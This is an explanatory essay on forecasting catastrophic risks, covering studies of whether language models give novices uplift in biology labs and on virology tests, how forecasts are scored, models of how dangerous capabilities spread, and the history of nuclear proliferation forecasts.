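In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters conditional questions about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They first asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

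The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. For each question, the person or model taking the test has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Experts get most questions wrong, although they can use any resource except AI and their colleagues. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A model developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

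Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. Researchers ran the comparison soon after the survey and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also reached another of the study's thresholds by then, on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

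The two risk figures can be checked against the dates. If q is the chance that AI passes the test in time, then:

> overall risk = q × risk if AI passes + (1 − q) × risk if it does not

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk if AI passes is 1.5%, then q, the probability that AI passes, cannot be above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This check is rough, since the two medians may come from different people, but it fits a panel that thought AI was years away from passing. It also implies that a consistent forecaster should have raised the overall estimate a great deal on learning that AI had passed.

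The study also asked how safeguards would change the risk, which was useful to know whichever date was right. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

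In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI could help people do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (Righetti is a senior author of this paper and also worked on the 2025 forecasting study.)

The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve, but not how to do it or which materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing human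 cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the tasks, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

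So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks, including two outside the core. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped modestly or not at all, but it probably did not triple the chance of success.

### What the forecasters had expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the wet lab study would complete the core tasks, before anyone knew the outcome.

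| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Most forecasters were more clearly wrong about how the AI group would do than about how novices would do with only the internet. The forecasts for the internet-only group may not have been far off. Five of the 76 people in that group succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 2% to 15%, a range that includes both the 8% and 12% forecasts. The interval for the AI group is about 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high.

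The virologists, by contrast, expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. Yet their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double the rate. The virologists' ratio was closer to the pooled estimate of 1.4. A ratio of two medians is not any one person's forecast, but it shows that which group forecasts best can depend on the quantity being scored.

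The groups were also small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, though, the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the samples. The result slightly favours people with a forecasting record and is a good reason to put them on a panel alongside the specialists.

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 panel members learned the trial's results, saw each other's forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably.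 Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These changes were modest, as they should be, because laboratory skill is only one part of the risk. The panel had also said that its median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk.

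The results of the first and second studies are hard to reconcile. The 2025 experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done that before the second survey began, but the median there was still 0.3%. The two panels were different, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind. However, the second question covered more kinds of outbreak, which should have raised the estimate. Forecasters may find the prospect of AI matching virologists on a test more alarming than they do after it has happened and no disaster has followed. To test this, an organiser would have to ask the original forecasters again once the condition has come true.

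### Where AI did help novices

The effect was large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems, with or without AI. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high.

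On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. With AI, they also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, by 41% to 31%, but not on one about molecular biology. Only ten people did the written tests, although each answered many questions, and a separate group of 47 did the coding tasks.

AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, where novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The organisers had given everybody the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models make the result less reliable.

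Tests of planning have found less uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had specialists rate attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without an unreleased model. The study confirmed a material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. It suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial of novices could miss the people whom AI helps most.

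### Why test scores and laboratory success came apart

The Virology Capabilities Test was a proxy for how much a model could help in the laboratory. Forecasters underestimated how fast scores on it would rise, then overestimated how much a high-scoring model would help a novice. A proxy tracks a capability only while it measures what holds people back, and the test did not measure the main bottlenecks in the trial.

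The AI group's success rate at growing cells was 1.25 times the comparison group's. If nothing else had changed, this would have raised overall success from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person among 77. Most of those who failed did so at other steps, chiefly assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that a lack of tacit knowledge only partly explained the trial's result. Many people took it to be the barrier, since a chatbot cannot train anyone's hands. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their co-workers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

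| AI group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they asked for, but many had also asked for extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 were ready for the practical work. The success rate at that work is 21% if all 56 are counted as ready, and 41% if only the 29 are. Those 29 may have been abler than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Even so, bad advice from AI stopped many people before their manual skill made any difference.

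This is surprising because the models could match top virologists, but they did so on well-posed questions written by experts. A novice has to realise that there is a question to ask, describe the problem and notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%, about half as much.

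*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but need years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. It is an advocacy piece, meant to persuade governments not to rely on inexperience as a defence. The trial partly supports its argument, because more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few novices completed all the core tasks, and those tasks left out much of what an attacker would face.

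### How far the trial can be trusted

Hong and colleagues sized the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, it was too small, with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore evidence against a large uplift but provides little evidence about a small one.

Real attackers would have more trouble than the participants in some ways and less in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, so success would not have shown that anyone could carry out a whole project. But participants could work on the tasks only during sessions, and many did not use AI well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment may be the easiest way to describe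 it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models are also out of date, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released much stronger ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. If the bottleneck was partly wrong advice, it could disappear much faster than a bottleneck that depended on practice.

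After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that the AI-assisted success rate would be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the panel put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, which is a very narrow range given that the models would be new. The panel had already overestimated the effect once, and it may have overcorrected by keeping its new forecasts too close to the trial's result. Forecasters who think the reanalysis is right should expect a higher success rate and give a wider range.

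### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a common one in 1950. For each route, take the probability that the forecaster gave and subtract 1 if that route came first or 0 if it did not. Then square the results and add them up:

> Brier score = Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose a forecaster gives three routes a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the first to make the technology dangerous, and the third route turns out to be first. The score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.8², or 0.98. Someone who gave all three equal odds would score 0.67. Some people halve the score on yes-or-no questions, so scores are comparable only if they use the same version.

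| Which route comes first | Forecast of 50/30/20 | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| The 50% route | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| The 30% route | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The 20% route | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Under the Brier rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, reporting those figures gives an expected score of 0.62, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 80%, 15% and 5% would give a better score if the most likely outcome occurred, but the expected score would worsen to 0.76.

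The Brier score also rewards leaving room for unlisted routes. Suppose a forecaster who gave three routes 50%, 30% and 20% moves a fifth of the total probability to "anything else", which makes the forecast 40/24/16/20. The score worsens by 0.10 if the favourite comes first and improves by 0.50 if an unlisted route does.

For rare events, the logarithmic rule is often better. It scores a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then happened gets an infinitely bad score. If an epidemic struck, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% would get nearly the same Brier scores, 1.99 and 1.94, but logarithmic scores of 5.8 and 4.2.

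### Why one outcome proves little

If 50/30/20 were exactly the right odds, the forecaster would still score as badly as 0.98 one time in five, when the third route came first. They would beat someone who gave all three routes equal odds only when the favourite came first, which is half the time. Their average advantage would be just 0.05 points per question, and luck moves each score by much more than that. After ten independent questions like this one, they would still be behind 26% of the time. Their expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 115 questions. No technology has that many first arrivals, so forecasters have to build a record on other questions.

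Estimates of yearly risk are even harder to check. If one expert puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, ten years without an epidemic favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. Questions about tests and trials resolve much sooner, so they are worth asking alongside questions about the risk itself.

However, several questions about one trial are not independent tests. Parry and colleagues chose their 15 best forecasters using 12 questions about the Active Site trial, and anyone who overestimated the novices would have done badly on many of them. A better record requires separate trials, and a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes running one about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and the post's author, who helped run it, thinks skilled staff will be harder to find than money.

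## Forecasting how a capability spreads after it first appears

Once somebody has a dangerous capability, forecasters need to know who will have it next and how soon. They can choose among several models, which need different information and predict different things.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | Number of eventual adopters, and two rates of adoption | New adopters each year | The number of eventual adopters is usually a guess |
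| Hazard | Each actor's means and motives | Each actor's chance per year | Past cases are few and often secret |
| Adoption capacity | Money and organizational change required | Which actors are able to adopt | No dates, and capacity is hard to measure |
| Falling cost | Today's cost and its rate of decline | When each actor can afford it | Ignores whatever money cannot buy |

### The Bass model

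The marketing scholar Frank Bass introduced his model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) (the odd word order is a misprint). He tested it on sales of eleven household products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. Some buyers decide independently, while others imitate people who have already bought. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, give a version that works one period at a time:

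> new adopters this year = (p + q × A ÷ N) × (N − A)

N is the number of actors who will eventually adopt, and A is the number who have adopted so far. p is the rate of independent adoption, and q is the strength of imitation. The first bracket is a hazard rate that rises as adopters accumulate, and the second is the number of actors who have yet to adopt.

Suppose 100 companies will eventually adopt a technology, and p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, close to the averages for consumer products. In the first year, 0.03 × 100 = 3 companies adopt. In the second, the hazard rate is 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 4.2%, and 97 companies are left, so about four more adopt.

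| Year | Hazard rate | New adopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.4 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 10.8% | 8.7 | 28.2 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 11.5 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 31.8% | 8.9 | 80.8 |

The totals trace an S-curve that is steepest in year 8 and then flattens as fewer companies are left to adopt. Halving p to 0.015 delays the steepest year to year 10. If q is smaller than p, adoption is fastest at the start and then declines, as with ticket sales for a blockbuster film, so the totals don't form an S-curve.

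A forecaster can learn very little about N from the early years. If only 30 companies will ever adopt, with p at 0.10 and q at 0.51, the total after three years is 12.1, almost the same as the 12.5 in the table. After ten years it is 30, compared with 81 in the table. Lilien and colleagues therefore recommend estimating N separately, for example by asking people whether they intend to buy. That works for televisions, but governments and criminals have good reasons to lie about whether they intend to acquire a weapon.

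Forecasters can also borrow p and q from a similar product, but most of the available records come from products that succeeded, so the borrowed figures make spread look too likely. The basic model also assumes that earlier adoptions only encourage later ones. A government whose neighbour acquires a weapon may want one too, but it may instead look for an ally or build a defence. The model fits thousands of companies adopting a tool much better than it fits a handful of states deciding whether to build a bomb.

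### Hazard models

When there are few actors, forecasters can estimate each one's yearly chance of acquiring the capability. Singh and Way (2004) did this for states, using historical data, in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*. They found that the spread of nuclear weapons was strongly associated with economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. Economic development mostly gives a state the means to acquire the weapons, and the other three affect its motive.

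If h₁ is the chance in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second and so on, then:

> chance of acquiring within T years = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

The following figures are invented. A state with average industry and no serious enemy has a 1% chance of acquiring the capability each year. Strong industry multiplies this by 3, a hostile neighbour multiplies it by 4, and an ally's promise of protection multiplies it by 0.25.

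| State | Chance per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong industry, hostile neighbour | 12% | 72% |
| Average industry, hostile neighbour | 4% | 34% |
| Strong industry, hostile neighbour, protecting ally | 3% | 26% |
| Strong industry, no serious enemy, protecting ally | 0.75% | 7% |

The last column adds up to an expected 1.4 new holders in ten years. Forecasters can also change one condition and recalculate. If the third state loses its ally after five years, its ten-year chance rises from 26% to 55%. One state's success may also make its rivals more likely to follow, in which case the chance of several new holders is higher than multiplying their separate chances would give.

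The statistical evidence behind such multipliers is weak. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered important. Only a minority explained past cases well, and even fewer improved predictions. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, add that researchers often leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, and that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous. With so few cases, small changes in how researchers classify events can change the findings, according to CSIS's article on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. For instance, if there were ten acquisitions in 1,000 state-years, reclassifying two of them as non-acquisitions would lower the base rate by a fifth.

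One way to test a hazard model is to enter data from a past year and check whether the output matches what states were doing at the time. Researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, did this and acknowledged that their models were "not perfectly calibrated". They treated Singh and Way's classification of states as correct, so any mistakes in it also affected the test.

### Money and organization

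A state or group that wants a capability may still be unable to adopt it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that adopting a military innovation takes both the money to buy or build it and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. His adoption-capacity theory predicts that rich states will adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing routines, while poorer states will look for alternatives such as alliances. Money matters less when an innovation is cheap but disruptive, and flexible organizations should then adopt it before rigid ones.

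Suicide bombing is a cheap, disruptive innovation. To predict which terrorist groups would adopt it, Horowitz used a group's age as a measure of its flexibility. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, critics argued that age does not fit the management research behind the theory and that size would be a better measure. The dispute matters to forecasters because a small, old group would count as rigid by age but might count as flexible by size.

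The theory is still a useful check on forecasts based only on money. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had the money for biological weapons but not the skills. The theory gives no dates, though, so forecasters have to combine it with something that does, such as a cost trend.

### Falling cost

If the price of a fixed capability halves every year, one that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.6 million in six years, because six halvings divide the price by 64. If each halving also doubles the number of organisations that can afford the capability, 64 times as many will be able to afford it by then.

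Real prices have sometimes fallen faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation required every nine months. Together these two trends would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, which explains most of the fall.

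Estimates for newer AI models vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running a model to reach a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On a test of graduate-level science, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so a single average can be badly wrong for the level that matters.

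Training costs matter to actors who want to build a model themselves. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing capability has been falling 16- to 60-fold a year. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. If cost fell at the same rate as computation, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $1.6 million after six years at 2-fold a year, or after about nine months at 200-fold.

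Some costs hardly fall at all, and who can afford the capability will eventually depend on the costs that fall slowest. If $10 million of the $100 million pays for staff and buildings that never get cheaper, and the rest halves every year, the total after six years is $11.4 million. It would be $1.6 million if the whole budget halved every year.

### Why the leader may still meet a danger first

Cheaper computing helps the leaders as well as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues distinguish between an access effect, in which more actors can reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which each actor can reach a higher level for the same cost.

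Suppose a model's score rises by one point each time its developer can afford twice as much effective computation, and the cost of that computation halves every year. A leading company spends $160 million on each model and a smaller one spends $10 million. The leader's budget is 16 times as large, which is four doublings, so it stays four points ahead.

| Year | Leader's score | Smaller company's score |
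|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 |

If models become dangerous at 12 points, the leader reaches that score in year 2 and the smaller company in year 6. By then the leader is at 16 points, and its models may pose a new danger. The earlier formula for when a route becomes affordable gives the same four-year lag if the leader's spending is the cost and the smaller company's spending is the budget.

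If costs halved every six months, the lag would shrink from four years to two, but the leader would still be four points ahead.

Leaders are also spending 3.5 times more each year to train the largest models, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. A follower whose budget stays flat will fall further behind. Leaders also publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI published details of the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

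Pilz and colleagues describe how followers can catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so leaders can hardly improve on them, however much they spend. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, the leader will eventually have no better model to defend with than followers have. In some areas, a better model might not help much, because attacking is much easier than defending.

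A specialised model could also be an exception to the pattern. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, a general language model developed in the same year. A small laboratory might therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. The first developer with a dangerous capability may not notice it, because some capabilities become apparent only after many people have used a model.

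### Measuring the lag

To measure how far one group is behind another, draw both groups' best scores over time, with dates along the bottom. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a given score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this formula, in slightly different words:

> lag = date the follower reaches a score − earliest date the leader reached that score or higher

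The scores and dates here are invented, with records running to December 2026.

| Score | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 months |
| 50 | September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 months |
| 60 | March 2025 | March 2026 | 12 months |
| 70 | July 2025 | July 2026 | 12 months |
| 80 | November 2025 | Not yet | At least 13 months |

The four completed lags average 11.5 months. Leaving out the last row would make the follower look closer than it is, because the longest lags are the most likely to be unfinished.

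The vertical gap between the curves, in points, can change while the lag stays about the same. In January 2025 the leader was 10 points ahead, 50 to 40. In July 2025 it was 20 points ahead, 70 to 50, because it had started improving faster.

The danger can also grow while the lag stays constant. Suppose a model that scores 60 can help a novice carry out a serious attack. The follower reached 60 in March 2026 and 70 four months later, without gaining on the leader. If anyone can download the follower's model, the public now has a capability that only the leader had a year earlier.

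The result also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with the best closed ones, which are available only through their developers. In 2026 it found that open models lagged by an average of four months if catching up meant being statistically hard to distinguish from the closed model, and six months if it meant having a higher estimated score. The average gap was 8 points on an index whose leading score rises 14 points a year, or about seven months of progress. Epoch AI warns that the true lag may be longer, because developers of open models may tune them more to public tests and leading companies do not release all their best models.

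Defenders can treat the lag as preparation time, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If the lag is six months and defenders take two months to learn about the capability, they have four months to prepare. They will have less time if the follower steals the capability.

### How a capability reaches its next holder

The cost and lag calculations above assume that each actor develops the capability for itself. Often there is a shortcut.

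| Channel | What the new holder gets | What determines the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a released file | A working copy | Download time and suitable computers |
| Theft | A working copy, designs or methods | When a theft succeeds |
| Publication | Instructions or code | Skills and equipment the reader still lacks |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Methods and tacit knowledge | Time to recruit people and rebuild the work |
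| Independent rediscovery | The ability to make it and improve it | Budget, effort and the rate at which costs fall |

Copying is usually the fastest way for a capability to spread. Anyone with the right computers can run an open-weight model within hours of its release. If the developer instead offers access through its own servers, more people can use the capability, but the developer keeps control of it.

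A capability can spread through publication almost as fast as through copying, or it can take many years, depending on what else the reader needs. Anyone can run the published code for an attack on an encryption scheme. Iraq chose a published method for enriching uranium and was still installing the machines, called calutrons, almost a decade later.

Independent rediscovery is slower than theft, but a group that rediscovers a capability can keep improving it. A group that steals a finished model catches up with the leader immediately, then falls behind again unless it also learns how to make the next one. Rediscovery may still be faster than the original discovery, because the second group knows that the goal is possible and may know which approaches failed.

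Forecasters can treat the channels as competing routes and ask which will deliver the capability first. Suppose a company will rediscover a method in exactly four years, but theft has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year. There is a 33% chance that theft comes first, and the expected lag falls from 4 years to about 3.3. Most of the time the lag will still be four years, but occasionally it will be a few months, which will badly surprise defenders who plan around the average.

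Forecasters also have to estimate how many actors each channel reaches. A theft may give the capability to one government, while a public release makes it available to everyone at once.

### Access, successful use or harm?

A forecast of spread can be about access, successful use or harm, and readers can tell which by asking what event would prove it right. A forecast about access is right if someone can buy, download or afford the capability. A forecast about successful use is right if someone completes the dangerous task under realistic conditions, and a forecast about harm is right if people die or lose money.

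Cost trends and lags in test scores forecast access. The Bass model usually does too, since it counts first purchases. Adoption-capacity theory comes closer to forecasting successful use, and a hazard model can forecast any of the three, depending on which event its author counted. In AISI's tests, an open model may match an earlier closed one at attacking a simulated network. Those networks have no active defenders, so a matching score does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

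Far fewer groups can succeed in misusing a tool than have access to it. If 10,000 groups can get a tool, 1% of them try to misuse it and 5% of those succeed, there are five successful attacks. Doubling access would produce ten only if the new groups were as willing and as skilled as the original ones. In the 2025 laboratory trial, only four of the 77 people with access to AI completed the core tasks.

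## Why nuclear weapons spread more slowly than forecast, and by another route

Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons go back to 1946, so they can be compared with what happened. American analysts expected the first rival bomb later than it came, and then predicted that far more would follow than did. They also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium.

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveys six decades of forecasts of nuclear proliferation for the Brookings Institution. In 1948 American intelligence gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, about ten months before that earliest date and five days after analysts had repeated both dates in a report. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American plutonium bomb, a shortcut that an estimate based only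 on Soviet industry would miss.

Later forecasts erred in the other direction.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | National Planning Association, a research group | Twelve states could build plutonium bombs within five years | Three of the twelve ever built nuclear weapons |
| February 1963 | Robert McNamara, US defence secretary | At least eight new nuclear states may emerge within ten years | Two did, and two more did later |
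| March 1963 | President Kennedy | There could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s | Three or four by 1980 |
| 1966 | US intelligence | Only India is in a position to go nuclear in the next several years | India tested in 1974 |
| 1966 | Leonard Beaton, a British scholar | There could be 32 nuclear states by 1995 | About seven |
| 1975 | CIA | Ten more states have the means and the incentive | Two of the ten built weapons |

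McNamara's eight were China, Israel, India, South Africa, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany. China tested a bomb in 1964, and most analysts think Israel had built one by about 1970. India tested in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four never built a bomb.

Neither McNamara nor Kennedy gave a probability, so their forecasts can't strictly be scored. McNamara's memorandum did rate each state's motives: "high" for France and China, "moderate to high" for Israel and Egypt, "moderate" for West Germany, and "low" or "unclear" for the rest. A month later, Kennedy publicly gave a much larger number of possible nuclear states, without any ratings.

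American forecasts of China's first nuclear test were nearly right about the date but wrong about the route. In 1960 American intelligence expected a test between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 it thought technical trouble and the loss of Soviet aid might delay the test by several years, and in 1963 it moved its estimate earlier again. All these forecasts assumed a plutonium bomb. The CIA thought China would have enriched uranium ready in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969. China tested a uranium bomb in October 1964, which would have surprised an analyst waiting for signs of plutonium production.

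### Intelligence agencies and independent experts

Until 1964 independent experts were more pessimistic about proliferation than the intelligence agencies. In 1960 the agencies judged that Italy, Norway, Switzerland and several other countries could build a bomb but that none of them was interested. The National Planning Association's forecasts, which Yusuf singles out as the only ones that explained their basis, relied mainly on measures of technology and industry, so they largely missed whether countries wanted a bomb.

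After China's test, the agencies became as pessimistic as the experts, and some experts became even more pessimistic. In 1962 Beaton and John Maddox had listed ten states, giving the date by which each could build a bomb and, separately, its attitude to having one. They described China as wanting a bomb, and India and Israel as creating the option of having one. Of the ten, only those three went on to build nuclear weapons. Beaton and Maddox did not predict this, because they expected India and Israel to hold back. In 1966 Beaton published his forecast of 32 nuclear states, which Yusuf calls little more than conjecture.

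The agencies' forecasts were better overall, but erratic. In 1963 they treated Sweden and West Germany as leading candidates to acquire nuclear weapons, and by 1966 they had dropped both. The comparison mostly covers the Cold War, because the US government has released few later estimates.

Yusuf found that every state that built nuclear weapons had been on at least one forecaster's list beforehand, but the lists were so long that this is less impressive. If every state that forecasters ever treated as a leading candidate had built nuclear weapons, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when he wrote, instead of nine.

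### Why the forecasts were too high

Yusuf argues that the forecasts were wrong mainly because forecasters assumed that countries able to build a bomb would build one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. But Canada had been able to make them since 1957, according to Beaton and Maddox, and had chosen not to.

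The size of this error is easy to see if the forecaster writes out the steps:

> new nuclear states = states able to try × chance that each decides to × chance that each then succeeds

Suppose 20 states are able to try to build nuclear weapons, each has a 25% chance of deciding to try, and 60% of those that try will succeed. The forecast is then three new nuclear states. A forecaster who assumes that every able state will try replaces the 25% with 100% and forecasts twelve.

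Separating motive from ability would have improved the forecasts but not corrected every error. McNamara rated the motives of India and South Africa, among other states, "low" or "unclear", and both built bombs. He rated Egypt's "moderate to high", and it never built one. A state's motives in ten years' time are harder to estimate than its industry because governments, enemies and allies change.

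Forecasters also overreacted to single events. In 1966 American intelligence named only India as close to acquiring nuclear weapons, but the CIA's list, made a year after India's test, had ten candidates. A test is a good reason to reassess the country's rivals, but it provides very little evidence about Argentina or Spain. Yusuf describes similar jumps in pessimism after China's test in 1964 and after the exposure of a nuclear black market in 2003.

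Some of the forecasts may have helped prevent what they predicted. Yusuf thinks intelligence warnings may have encouraged Presidents Kennedy and Johnson to pursue arms control, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. American promises to defend allies also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. Policy may therefore explain part of the gap between forecast and outcome, though nobody can say how much.

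### The centrifuge returns

For decades most people thought of plutonium as the usual route to a bomb. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that uranium enrichment was the more obscure route until centrifuges spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

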